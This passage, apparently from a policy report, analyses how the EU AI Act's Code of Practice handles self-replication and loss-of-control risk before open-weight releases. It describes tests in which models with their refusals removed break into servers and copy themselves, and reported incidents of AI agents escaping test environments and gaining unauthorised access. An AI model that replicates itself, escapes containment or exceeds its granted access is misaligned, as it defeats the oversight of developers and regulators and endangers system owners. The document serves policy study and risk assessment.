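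Signatories compile their own list of possible systemic risks, study the nature and sources of each, and decide which ones their model poses. They must then add the four specified risks, whatever they decided about the others. CSET, the Georgetown research group whose explainer NTIA had cited, also concludes that providers must always assess these four. Loss of control is one of them, so a signatory cannot exclude it at the outset as speculative.

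In the Code, Samwald and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, particularly where the lack or quality of scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". They ask signatories to extrapolate from research trends when identifying risks. A provider that did so from the rapid rise in UK AISI's replication scores would plan for models that replicate better than the ones it had seen. NTIA, by contrast, had taken the immaturity of AI agents as a reason not to examine self-replication risk further.

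A provider that has to assess the risk of loss of control may still conclude that its model's risk is acceptable and release it. The depth of the assessment should also be proportionate. The third draft explains that if a simple but rigorous test shows beyond reasonable doubt that a model lacks the necessary abilities, more elaborate tests are unnecessary. So if a model cannot install software on an open server, its provider would not need to run a month-long trial against professional defenders.

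The Code therefore requires less evidence to start an inquiry than a government would probably want before restricting a release. This seems reasonable for self-replication, because outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, and a developer cannot recall published weights if someone later finds a dangerous ability. Lawmakers acknowledged part of this problem when they wrote that a model's full capabilities might become clearer after it reaches the market (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*).

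The rules leave providers uncertain about what they must show. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law, as a flexible and unclear legal category, rather than resolving it. Self-replication is one example, because the Code's definition of loss of control does not specify how often a model must copy itself, against what defences, or for how long the copies must survive before the risk becomes serious. Two providers could run the same experiment, get the same 33% success rate, and reach opposite conclusions about the risk.

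Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still assess systemic risks and their sources under Article 55 if its model falls within the Act's systemic-risk class. It can choose another way to comply, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, but it would then have to justify its treatment of self-replication without being able to rely on the Code's list.

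## What EU rules require before an open-weight release

EU law does not forbid developers from publishing a model that can copy itself. If the model is in the AI Act's systemic-risk class, the developer must assess the risk of losing control of it and find that risk acceptable before publishing. A developer that follows the Code of Practice largely decides what counts as acceptable. The European Commission can challenge that judgement, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers or make them recall a model. For open-weight models, these powers are far more effective before publication than afterwards.

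### The open-source exemption

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models can skip the documentation and the representative if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. They still need the copyright policy and the summary. The European Commission points out in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that an open release may reveal little about the training data.

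The exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class because the reasons for granting it are unrelated to safety. Lawmakers thought that open models help research and the economy, and that publishing a model already provides much of the transparency the documents are for. But letting anyone inspect a model does not reduce its ability to copy itself.

Whether a developer must consider self-replication depends on the model's classification, not its licence. The exemption never covers the duty to assess systemic risks, and developers of models below the systemic-risk class have no such duty, even if the models are closed. A developer also cannot get a model out of that class by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission does not accept them as a ground for exclusion.

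The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses or above a certain number of users.

A provider may verify the identity of people who download the model, and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety in its licence, without losing the exemption. A licence could therefore ban self-replicating agents and still count as open source. Such a ban might make a careless company more cautious, but it would do little to deter someone launching a worm. Verification is also weak, because the licence must allow a verified user to pass the model on.

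### Who answers for a modified model

Anyone who modifies a model becomes its provider, with a provider's duties, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training computation. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training computation, and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

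Training away a model's refusals takes nothing like that much. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 million tokens of new examples, the usual estimate gives:

6 × 100 billion × 10 million = 6 × 10^18 operations

This is less than 1/500,000 of the threshold. A person who strips out the safeguards and shares the result would not become a provider under this test, even if the change made replication much more likely. The European Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk, because the test is only indicative. But its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

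Responsibility therefore stays mostly with the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third rule by saying that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Someone removing the model's refusals is one of the easiest things to foresee about an open-weight release.

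A site such as Hugging Face does not become the provider of a model that a developer uploads to it. A developer can avoid becoming a provider in the EU by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. Another company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider. The exclusion changes who has legal duties, but it would not keep a self-replicating model off European servers.

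### Assessing loss of control before release

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the compute threshold, so the notice may be due before training ends. A signatory of the Code must also have a safety framework in place within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. The framework describes how the company will assess its models and what level of risk it will accept.

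Every signatory must assess loss of control, so the first thing it can decide is how to describe the ways this could happen. Samwald and colleagues list the release strategy and a model's "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the potential sources of systemic risk, and a developer that plans to publish the weights can hardly dismiss either.

Signatories then write scenarios for each risk, but they decide how many are appropriate and how detailed to make them. The developer of a closed model might concentrate on an agent escaping from the company's servers. A developer who plans to release the weights has more reason to consider a criminal who builds a worm, or a careless user who gives an agent too much access. The Code does not prescribe these scenarios, so a developer could overlook the most likely route to an outbreak.

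The rules on testing are stricter. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what the model can do, and must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse it. They must have adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer looks for qualified ones and cannot find any, or the model counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier one.

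These rules are the same for open and closed models, but any reasonably skilled user could remove an open-weight model's safeguards on the day of release.

Test results must also be a fair guide to how a model behaves outside the laboratory, and developers can help show that they are by recording how the test differed from real conditions. A developer that repeated the Palisade experiments would have to account for the undefended servers and the addresses supplied to the agent. It might argue that real targets are harder to break into, but the AI Office could reply that someone building a worm would improve the agent's software.

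Finally, the signatory estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, either as a number or in words such as "moderate". For self-replication, words may be more appropriate, since nobody has data on how long copies would survive attempts to remove them. A severity estimate for public weights should allow for somebody relaunching the model after the copies are removed.

### Setting the limit and deciding whether to release

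For loss of control, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. Signatories may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four risks that everyone must assess. The Code gives no figures for any tier. Each signatory defines its own tiers and explains why they keep the risk acceptable.

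The company also needs a safety margin to allow for safeguards that fail, later improvements, and tests that understate a model's abilities. Publishing a model's weights is a good reason for a wider margin, because users may keep improving the software around the model for years.

A signatory may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or it can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and reassess the model. It must also keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. The rule on foreseeable risks is particularly important for open weights, because the developer must account for any later danger before release.

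Withdrawing or recalling a model achieves little once people have its weights. Samwald and colleagues also mention changing the licence as a way to restrict a model. A new licence might influence a hosting company, but not an agent already running on a hacked server.

Signatories explain their decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which contains the test results, the reasons for going ahead, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons.

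This timing is a serious weakness for open-weight models. The Code does not require the Office's approval before release, so officials might receive the full test results three weeks after thousands of people had downloaded the weights. With a closed model, they could still get the company to change or suspend the service. The Office encourages developers to cooperate informally during training, which could give it an earlier chance to object, but only if they are willing to share their results.

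### Which safeguards survive publication

Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer will release the model. The table compares the likely effects on self-replication of five of the examples from Samwald and colleagues.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Can remove some dangerous knowledge | Still works, unless users train the knowledge back in |
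| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | The developer can spot and block an attempt | Users who run the model themselves can leave the filters out |
| Training the model to refuse | Stops some attempts, though prompts may get round it | Users can remove the refusals cheaply |
| Giving access in stages | The developer can widen or narrow access | Works only until publication |
| Giving other people protective tools | Can help owners of servers to find copies | Still works |

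Filtering the training data is the safeguard that holds up best after a model's weights are published, but it is poorly suited to preventing self-replication. In the Palisade tests, the better models stood out mainly for their ability to install software, and a developer could not remove that skill without ruining the model for ordinary programming.

Staged access is the only example that refers directly to open weights. Samwald and colleagues suggest "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". This describes a delay, although the decision step also allows a developer never to publish the weights. A delay gives outside testers time to find problems and owners of GPU servers time to prepare. But a few months without incident on a monitored service would be little evidence of what people might do with a modified copy on their own machines.

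Until the weights are public, the developer must protect them from theft and prevent the model from copying them out itself, for example by running it in a sandbox. This duty ends on publication, because anyone can then download the weights. A closed model is also exempt if a more capable one is already available for download. The separate duty to maintain safety measures continues after publication, but by then the developer controls very few of them.

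The developer must also keep gathering information about the model. It cannot see private use, so it would have to rely on sources such as user reports, public forums, software repositories and known malware. It must send the AI Office a first report within five days if its model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if its model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A worm that broke into servers would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. That could take a while if the model is a modified copy on somebody else's machine.

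### When a model counts as "similarly safe"

A developer that shows a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model" does not have to use independent evaluators or publish a summary of its Model Report.

The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, and know of no difference in safeguards or "affordances" that would make the new model materially riskier. Samwald and colleagues group release strategies with affordances in their list of risk sources. A closed model should therefore not normally serve as the reference for an open-weight one, even if their scores are identical.

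An older open-weight model is a more plausible reference. Any model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can qualify without going through the Code's assessment, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The versions of Qwen and Mistral Large that did best in the Fudan University tests were on the market by then. The Code initially leaves the judgement to the developer, who might treat those results as such grounds or decide that copying to an open container was harmless.

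Small increases in risk can also add up, as they could under NTIA's comparison with already published weights. A model that qualifies as similarly safe and completes the rest of its assessment could become the reference for the next one. The Code guards against this better because each developer must find the total risk acceptable, not just the increase.

### A model that replicates in a third of its test runs

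Suppose a developer wants to publish a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The model refuses to attack servers, so the testers remove its refusals. In 20 of 60 runs, it then breaks into an undefended server with suitable GPUs and installs a working copy of itself. The measured success rate is 33%, and the true rate could plausibly be from 23% to 46%.

The consequences depend on the limit the developer wrote into its framework. The table shows four invented limits, each the point at which the developer would consider the risk unacceptable without further safeguards.

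| The developer's limit | Result | Publishing the weights | Offering hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in 50% of runs, without refusals | Not reached | Allowed, if the safety margin is adequate | Allowed |
| Success in 25% of runs, without refusals | Reached | Not allowed, unless new safeguards survive fine-tuning | Allowed, if monitoring and blocking reduce the risk enough |
| Any success against normal company defences, without refusals | Unknown | Not until the developer runs that test | Not until the developer runs that test |
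| Success in 25% of runs, with refusals in place | Not reached | Hard to justify, because users can remove the refusals | Allowed, if the refusals withstand attack |

The first two developers have the same model and the same evidence, yet only one may publish it. The Code does bar a signatory from leaving loss of control out of its assessment, testing only the version that refuses, or defending an open release by pointing to refusals that users can remove. But the text does not clearly forbid the release if the signatory tests the model properly and gives a reasoned case for a 50% limit.

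The AI Office could question the 50%. Since a population grows only if each copy makes more than one other on average, the success rate at which growth begins is:

1 ÷ the number of suitable targets each copy can try

If each copy can try five targets, the population starts to grow at a 20% success rate, so a limit of 50% would be much too lenient. If each copy finds only one target, the population cannot grow at any success rate. A developer that chose 50% would be assuming that copies find no more than two targets each, and it should have to explain that assumption. Nobody has measured how many targets a copy can find, so two companies could honestly justify very different limits.

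The developer could also hold the weights back and offer the model through its own service. If a rival then published an equally capable model that had passed its own assessment, the developer might be able to use the rival's model as a safe reference. That would make the same 33% easier to defend, although the developer's model would be no safer.

### What the Commission can do

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models on the market before the rules began to apply have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Many of the open-weight models used in early replication tests have this later deadline, if the rules cover them at all.

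The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require safety measures, and have a model recalled from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small laboratory could face a proportionally larger fine than a large one. A provider that follows the Code may receive a smaller fine.

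Officials can evaluate a model more easily when its weights are public, because they can download it and remove its refusals themselves. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission would still need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, when the results would be most useful.

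A recall order could end a closed model's availability in the EU, but an open-weight developer could comply fully and thousands of copies would still be in use. For open weights, the EU's enforcement powers work mainly as a deterrent, since a developer that expects a large fine for a careless assessment has a reason to be careful before it publishes.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its investigatory powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026 and notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring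 after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

The best-known cases involve loss of control more directly, but the models were closed. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the Office questioned OpenAI after an agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic after one of its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, so the Commission may have to settle that question before it can use the same powers against an open-weight developer.

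### How open-weight developers have met the rules

Mistral, the French company behind Mixtral, has signed the Code, and its October 2026 release of Mistral Large 4 followed the staged approach fairly closely. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, the company first offered a preview on 6 October through its own interface, where it monitored use and automatically blocked malicious requests. It planned a second, private interface for selected security companies and public authorities to test the model's hacking abilities before the weights came out. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned.

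The model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, by Mistral's own measurement. That figure applies better to people using the preview than to people who have the weights, since they can train the refusals away. Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier. The model's size gives some protection against self-replication, because all the examples in its documentation use eight GPUs and few machines that an agent might break into have that many.

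It is unclear whether Mistral had to assess loss of control for this model at all. The company's documents do not show how the model is classified under the Act, according to news.at. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 52 billion of them at each step, so it would have crossed the compute threshold at roughly 32 trillion training tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 52 billion) ≈ 32 trillion

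Alibaba used slightly more than that for Qwen 3, so Mistral Large 4 could be above or below the threshold. Either way, it probably does not qualify for the open-source exemption, because offering the model to others as a service requires a separate commercial licence, which is one of the restrictions the Commission's guidelines rule out.

Pierre Stock, a vice-president at Mistral, told Journal du Net that publishing the weights guarantees nobody can cut off access, because doing so is much harder once copies have spread across the internet. He presented this as a benefit for customers who worry about depending on a closed service. The spread of copies also means that a recall would achieve little if the model turned out to be dangerous.

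Meta declined to sign the Code, so for any model in the systemic-risk class it has to show compliance with Article 55 in another way. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information.

Chinese laboratories have the same duties if they place models on the EU market, which includes making weights available for download in the EU. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the more than 30 that received requests in August, though the Commission did not name them. Arab48 says the requests concerned safety and security, while Mondaq links the group of 30 to copyright and training data. If Mondaq is right, some of these companies may not have had to answer questions about loss of control.

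Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has delayed or refused an open-weight release over loss of control. Mistral held its weights back for about three weeks, but reportedly did so to test the model's hacking abilities and train it further. The Code does not require a company to announce that it has decided not to publish a model because the model could replicate. The Model Report is due only when a model goes on the market, and even then the company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

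## Objections to the EU rules and the replies

Few critics of the EU's Code of Practice have mentioned self-replication. Hugging Face and the digital-rights group CDT Europe came closest when they called loss of control too speculative to be among the risks providers must assess. Tests and incidents since then have weakened that objection but strengthened the complaint that developers set their own limits. Evidence cannot settle another dispute, over whether threats to fundamental rights should have the same status as loss of control.

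### Critics who had other reasons

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He did not mention self-replication or loss of control. Henry Papadatos had noted a few days earlier, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), that Meta's safety framework omitted loss of control. This omission does not show that Meta considers the risk implausible, because a company can omit a risk for many reasons.

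Papadatos also mentions a letter in which 46 technology executives asked for a two-year pause in the duties on general-purpose models. Asking for more time does not imply a view on any particular risk either.

According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers loss of control. The other two chapters deal with transparency and copyright, so a company can object to much of the Code without objecting to the part that concerns self-replication.

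### Whether loss of control is too speculative

Hugging Face took part in the drafting and published its objections to the first draft in December 2024. Its *EU AI Act* (2024) describes loss of control as "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". The company argued that the list of risks followed the safety frameworks of a few large developers, which had chosen and measured these risks without outside scrutiny. It was more worried about large-scale ordinary failures, such as a worldwide outage that starts with faulty AI-written code.

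By March 2025 the drafters had added self-replication to the definition of loss of control. In its response, *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face called the risk as defined "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard, without discussing self-replication separately. It also dismissed the research that the chairs of the drafting groups had cited in an FAQ. The company said that most of this research came from businesses that depend on their models seeming powerful, that the research described those models in overly human terms, and that outsiders knew too little about the models tested, especially their training data.

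CDT Europe's *Code of Practice First Draft CDT submission* (2024) makes a similar case. The group called loss of control "fuzzily conceptualised" and saw no clear evidence of severe risk. It feared that small companies and open-source projects would spend their limited resources on remote dangers instead of documented ones such as discrimination. It asked the drafters to list the least speculative risks first or state that the order was random.

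The sources CDT Europe cited do not support much of this. Besides its own comments to NTIA, it relied on Kapoor and colleagues and on NTIA's 2024 report. Kapoor and colleagues excluded takeover scenarios from their analysis, and NTIA declined to discuss loss of control in any depth, so neither is a case of looking for evidence of the risk and finding none.

The drafters relied on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of data is not a reason to ignore a risk, and did not claim that the evidence was complete. They also expected the rules to change. In a statement issued with the final Code and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to review the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years. Hugging Face had suggested making loss of control optional until the next review, which would have let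 large developers continue studying it. Both sides therefore wanted the list updated as evidence accumulated, but disagreed about what signatories should do in the meantime.

There is now more evidence of self-replication, which makes the "science fiction" objection hard to defend. Open-weight models have broken into servers and installed themselves there, though only on poorly defended servers. The complaint about commercial research is also weaker, because the main tests of self-replication come from a university, a nonprofit and a government institute. Many of these tests used open-weight models, so other researchers can repeat them, although public weights still reveal little about the training data. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The incident makes loss of control look less remote, though it is not evidence that a model would copy its weights.

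Hugging Face's objection about the definition was stronger. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, writes in *All Governances Papers* that policymakers still lack "an actionable, shared understanding" of what loss of control means. Apollo takes the risk seriously and has proposed its own classification, so the complaint does not come only from sceptics. Self-replication is easier to define than loss of control as a whole, since a tester can check whether a working copy exists, but it is difficult to decide when copies become a loss of control.

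Critics and supporters of the rules also disagree less about deliberate misuse than the talk of science fiction suggests. Hugging Face considered cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four compulsory risks, and its own proposed list of risks included attackers who use AI to find and exploit security flaws automatically. That would cover much of what a person does by releasing a self-replicating worm. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether an agent would replicate without being told to. The sceptics still have a case on that point, since UK AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in more than 30 systems.

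### Whether open developers can comply

Hugging Face also argued that having to assess loss of control gave open developers an "impossible challenge". If scientists do not agree on how to measure a risk, a developer cannot show that it has assessed it properly. A large company that publishes little about its methods can still produce results that look relevant, but small and open developers depend on methods that others can check and share. Hugging Face was disappointed that the third draft no longer encouraged larger developers to share their evaluations.

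Hugging Face did not say this about cyber offence. Testing for it might be expensive at first, but developers could bring the cost down by working together. The same reasoning applies to self-replication, which consists largely of breaking into machines and installing software. Researchers have now published ways of testing it, and the hardware is affordable. At the prices in the Palisade study, eight H100 GPUs rent for $20–32 an hour. If a developer ran 50 one-hour tests of a model that needs eight GPUs, with one machine for the agent and another as its target, the rent would be at most:

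50 × 2 × $32 = $3,200

Staff would cost more than that, and a very large model might need longer runs. Still, a developer that can pay for 10^25 operations of training can afford this test. The objection is stronger for other sources of loss of control, such as deception and misalignment, because testers there have no sign as definite as a working copy to look for.

In their FAQ, the chairs expected the rules for systemic-risk models to apply to only "5–15 companies", and the European Commission likewise described the safety section as relevant to a small number of providers. Hugging Face disagreed, because small teams were increasingly matching the best models by building on open ones. It also noted that the draft's calls for proportionate requirements mostly meant proportionate to the risk, not to the developer's size.

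The chairs later moved closer to Hugging Face's position on the number of developers. In their July 2025 statement, they repeated that they had written the safety chapter for 5–15 providers, but warned that the compute threshold might soon cover many models besides the most advanced. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one, and to give providers a quick way to contest their classification.

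*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports that the threshold already covered about 33 models and calls this a notable discrepancy with the intended scope. The comparison is not quite fair, since the chairs' range counts providers and one provider can have several models. At three models each, 33 models would come from 11 providers, which is within that range. The paper's forecast of hundreds of models is a better reason for concern.

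The threshold can also be too high to cover models that can self-replicate. Qwen3.6-27B probably falls below it but can copy itself to an undefended server. Raising the threshold would spare some small developers unnecessary work, but it would also exempt more models that are easy to run on other people's machines. A test of what a model can do would be a better way to spare those developers and still cover models that can self-replicate. The chairs suggested that the Commission consider capabilities as well as computing power.

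The final Code, as reproduced in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*, lets small and medium-sized signatories give less detail in their Model Reports, but they must still find the risk acceptable before release. This seems right for self-replication, because a small company's model can spread as easily as a large company's.

Open developers have another disadvantage, which Hugging Face did not raise in either post. Because they cannot monitor users after release, the Code may stop them from publishing a model that a closed developer could offer as a service. They may reasonably feel that this is unfair, but the stricter treatment reflects a higher risk. Relaxing the rules for developers who cannot monitor users would make the rules most lenient where a mistake is hardest to correct.

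### Rights risks left to providers' judgement

Civil-society groups, by contrast, objected more to what the third draft left optional than to what it made compulsory. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) protested that the drafters had downgraded the assessment of risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination and privacy violations.

In late March 2025, groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the children's charity 5Rights wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. The concerns in their letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), included child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The signatories warned that providers would now choose which of these risks to examine, and that outside evaluators would look only at those. They cited loss of control as an example of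 a risk on the compulsory list. They wanted the other risks to be compulsory too, and did not ask the drafters to remove loss of control.

The letter quotes the chairs as wanting to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to address human rights and child abuse material in any meaningful way. This is a good answer, because companies' existing work on a risk makes a rule easier to follow but does not show that the risk is more important than others.

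The signatories also rejected the argument that rights risks arise mainly in finished products and are therefore better left to the companies that build those products. They pointed out that developers influence these risks when they train and fine-tune a model. The argument also gives no reason to treat discrimination differently from self-replication, because whether a model can copy itself depends on the finished product too, including the software around the model and the permissions its user grants.

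The drafters' best argument is that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and biased decisions do not require an advanced model. In their July statement, the chairs called that specificity the core of the definition. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the Code for its "fundamental rights gap", but they partly accept this argument because machine-learning systems have discriminated since the 2010s. They think the problem would be difficult to fix without amending the Act.

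This defence could eventually weaken the rules on self-replication. The chairs asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". That would help a provider argue that self-replication no longer qualifies, now that mid-sized models can do it.

Hacker and colleagues describe a related "moving target problem", in which a model can stop counting as one of the most advanced because better ones appear, even though people use it exactly as before. They also note that older models may be more accessible to malicious users because they need less computing power. Both points fit open-weight models well, since copies remain in circulation after newer models overtake them, though Hacker and colleagues are not writing about self-replication. They would define systemic risk by the harm a model could do, and decide separately which developers have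 to comply. That would let the Commission recognise discrimination and self-replication as systemic risks in smaller models while still exempting small companies.

The final Code left the four compulsory risks unchanged. CSET explains that providers must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. However, they have more say in whether such a risk applies to their model.

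This disagreement is about how much weight to give discrimination and self-replication, a question of values that better tests of self-replication would not resolve. Discrimination is already happening and mostly affects people with little power to resist it. A self-replicating model might never cause serious harm, but if it did, the harm might be impossible to undo. The Commission could avoid part of the choice by requiring providers to assess both risks, at some cost to them. CDT Europe's point about limited resources is a reason for caution in applying that requirement to small developers, but a much weaker one for companies that spend billions on training.

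### Whether the rules are too weak

Other critics think the Code requires too little. Signing is voluntary, and Gil Gasiola (2025), in *The GPAI Code of Practice*, notes that providers judge whether a risk is acceptable by criteria they set themselves. He still considers the Code a promising step. Carey is more critical and argues that the Act leaves private companies to decide much of what systemic risk means. He thinks this looks like regulation but does not settle whether the risks exist or how far they extend.

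Carey calls the systemic risks of general-purpose models "speculative", as Hugging Face called loss of control, but he does not conclude that the law should leave them unregulated. He worries that when nobody knows how large a risk is, the company that wants to release the model gets to decide.

On voluntariness, Soder and Prović reply that the Act's duties bind providers whether or not they sign, and that the Commission can enforce them. Meta's refusal to sign therefore did not release it from assessing any model in the systemic-risk class.

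The objection that companies set their own acceptance criteria is harder to answer. AI Frontiers compares the Code with aviation, where the US regulator, not the manufacturer, sets the limit at fewer than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. Papadatos accepts that regulators could not yet set such limits for every AI risk, because methods of managing these risks were still immature. He also sees an advantage in making companies define their risk tiers in advance, which leaves them less room to adjust the limit once they know the results.

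That advantage is real, but a company can still choose a lenient limit at the start. The excuse that nobody knows how to measure the risk is also weaker now for self-replication. In July 2025, no published test had shown a model breaking into a server and installing itself there. Palisade's study has since reported a success rate for this, and regulators could ask every provider to report the same rate under the same conditions. They still could not derive a safe limit from it, because they do not know how many targets a copy would find outside the laboratory. But a common test would at least stop two developers from reaching opposite conclusions because they ran different experiments.

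The AI Office could issue guidance on which defences a target server should have, how many runs to carry out, and whether testers must first remove the model's refusals. The Commission would not need to rewrite the Code, because signatories agree to interpret the safety chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance. The chairs also asked the Office to issue guidance as the technology develops.

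Guidance would also help with timing. A review every two years may be too slow. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows more than thirtyfold between reviews:

2^(24 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 34

The chairs allowed for emergency updates, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases". They also complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the Office's work. They proposed a special unit for this and supported a call to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. The drafters and the critics who find the rules too weak largely agree on this point.

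Papadatos raises two further weaknesses, which matter less for open-weight models. He notes that the rules do not cover models a company uses only internally, where he sees a significant risk of loss of control. This gap is serious for closed laboratories, but a developer that publishes its weights in the EU has placed the model on the market. He also doubts that fines of up to 3% of turnover will deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. A small open developer might take the alternative maximum of €15 million more seriously.

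In their statement, the chairs did not say what should happen if a published model turns out to be dangerous. Stricter enforcement would not solve this, because the Commission cannot recall files from people it cannot identify. The Commission could reduce the problem by requiring developers to submit their full test results some weeks before publishing weights, instead of up to 15 business days afterwards. This would delay every open release, including the great majority that would prove harmless. Closed developers would have less reason to accept the same delay, since they can still withdraw a model after the AI Office has read the results.

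## Other ways to restrict a release: US law, China and developers' own policies

Outside the EU, almost no rule in force could stop a developer from publishing a model on the grounds that it can copy itself. In 2026, the US government delayed or cut off some closed models by telling companies whom they could serve, but this no longer works once anyone can download the weights. California and New York have passed laws that treat a model's escape from control as a danger, but these laws mainly require developers to disclose how they handle it. Developers' own policies can block a release, although Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat autonomous replication as a sufficient reason to do so.

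### US federal policy after July 2024

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, ending its requirement that developers report test results on self-replication. NTIA's report had only made recommendations, and no agency is known to have set up the indicators and thresholds it proposed. Zhang wrote in June 2026 that governments had acknowledged that restricting open-weight releases was one of the strongest safeguards, but that they had no clear mechanism for deciding when to do it.

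A week before the revocation, the Biden administration had applied NTIA's conclusion to export controls. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted open-weight models. The Bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with that much computation, and judged the best ones weaker than the best closed models. It also thought the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now", and promised, citing NTIA, that the government would keep monitoring those risks. It described the dangers of military use, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but not self-replication.

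The Bureau's reasons for controlling closed weights apply at least as strongly to published ones. It argued that a terrorist group that obtained the weights could keep the model's abilities permanently, and that further copying would be difficult to stop after a single leak. Publishing the weights has the same effect immediately. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because nobody would have reason to steal them. Each stronger open release would therefore have loosened the controls on closed models.

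Export law would be poorly suited to restricting open weights because the export regulations do not apply to published software and technology, according to the National Law Review. If the US government required a licence to publish weights, it might also face a free-speech challenge, as it did over encryption in the 1990s. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts how Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student, sued over a rule that required a licence to put his encryption program online. A federal judge held that code was protected speech, but the case ended without a final appeal ruling. The outcome for an AI developer is uncertain because courts have protected code mainly where it resembles ordinary communication, which a file of model weights hardly does.

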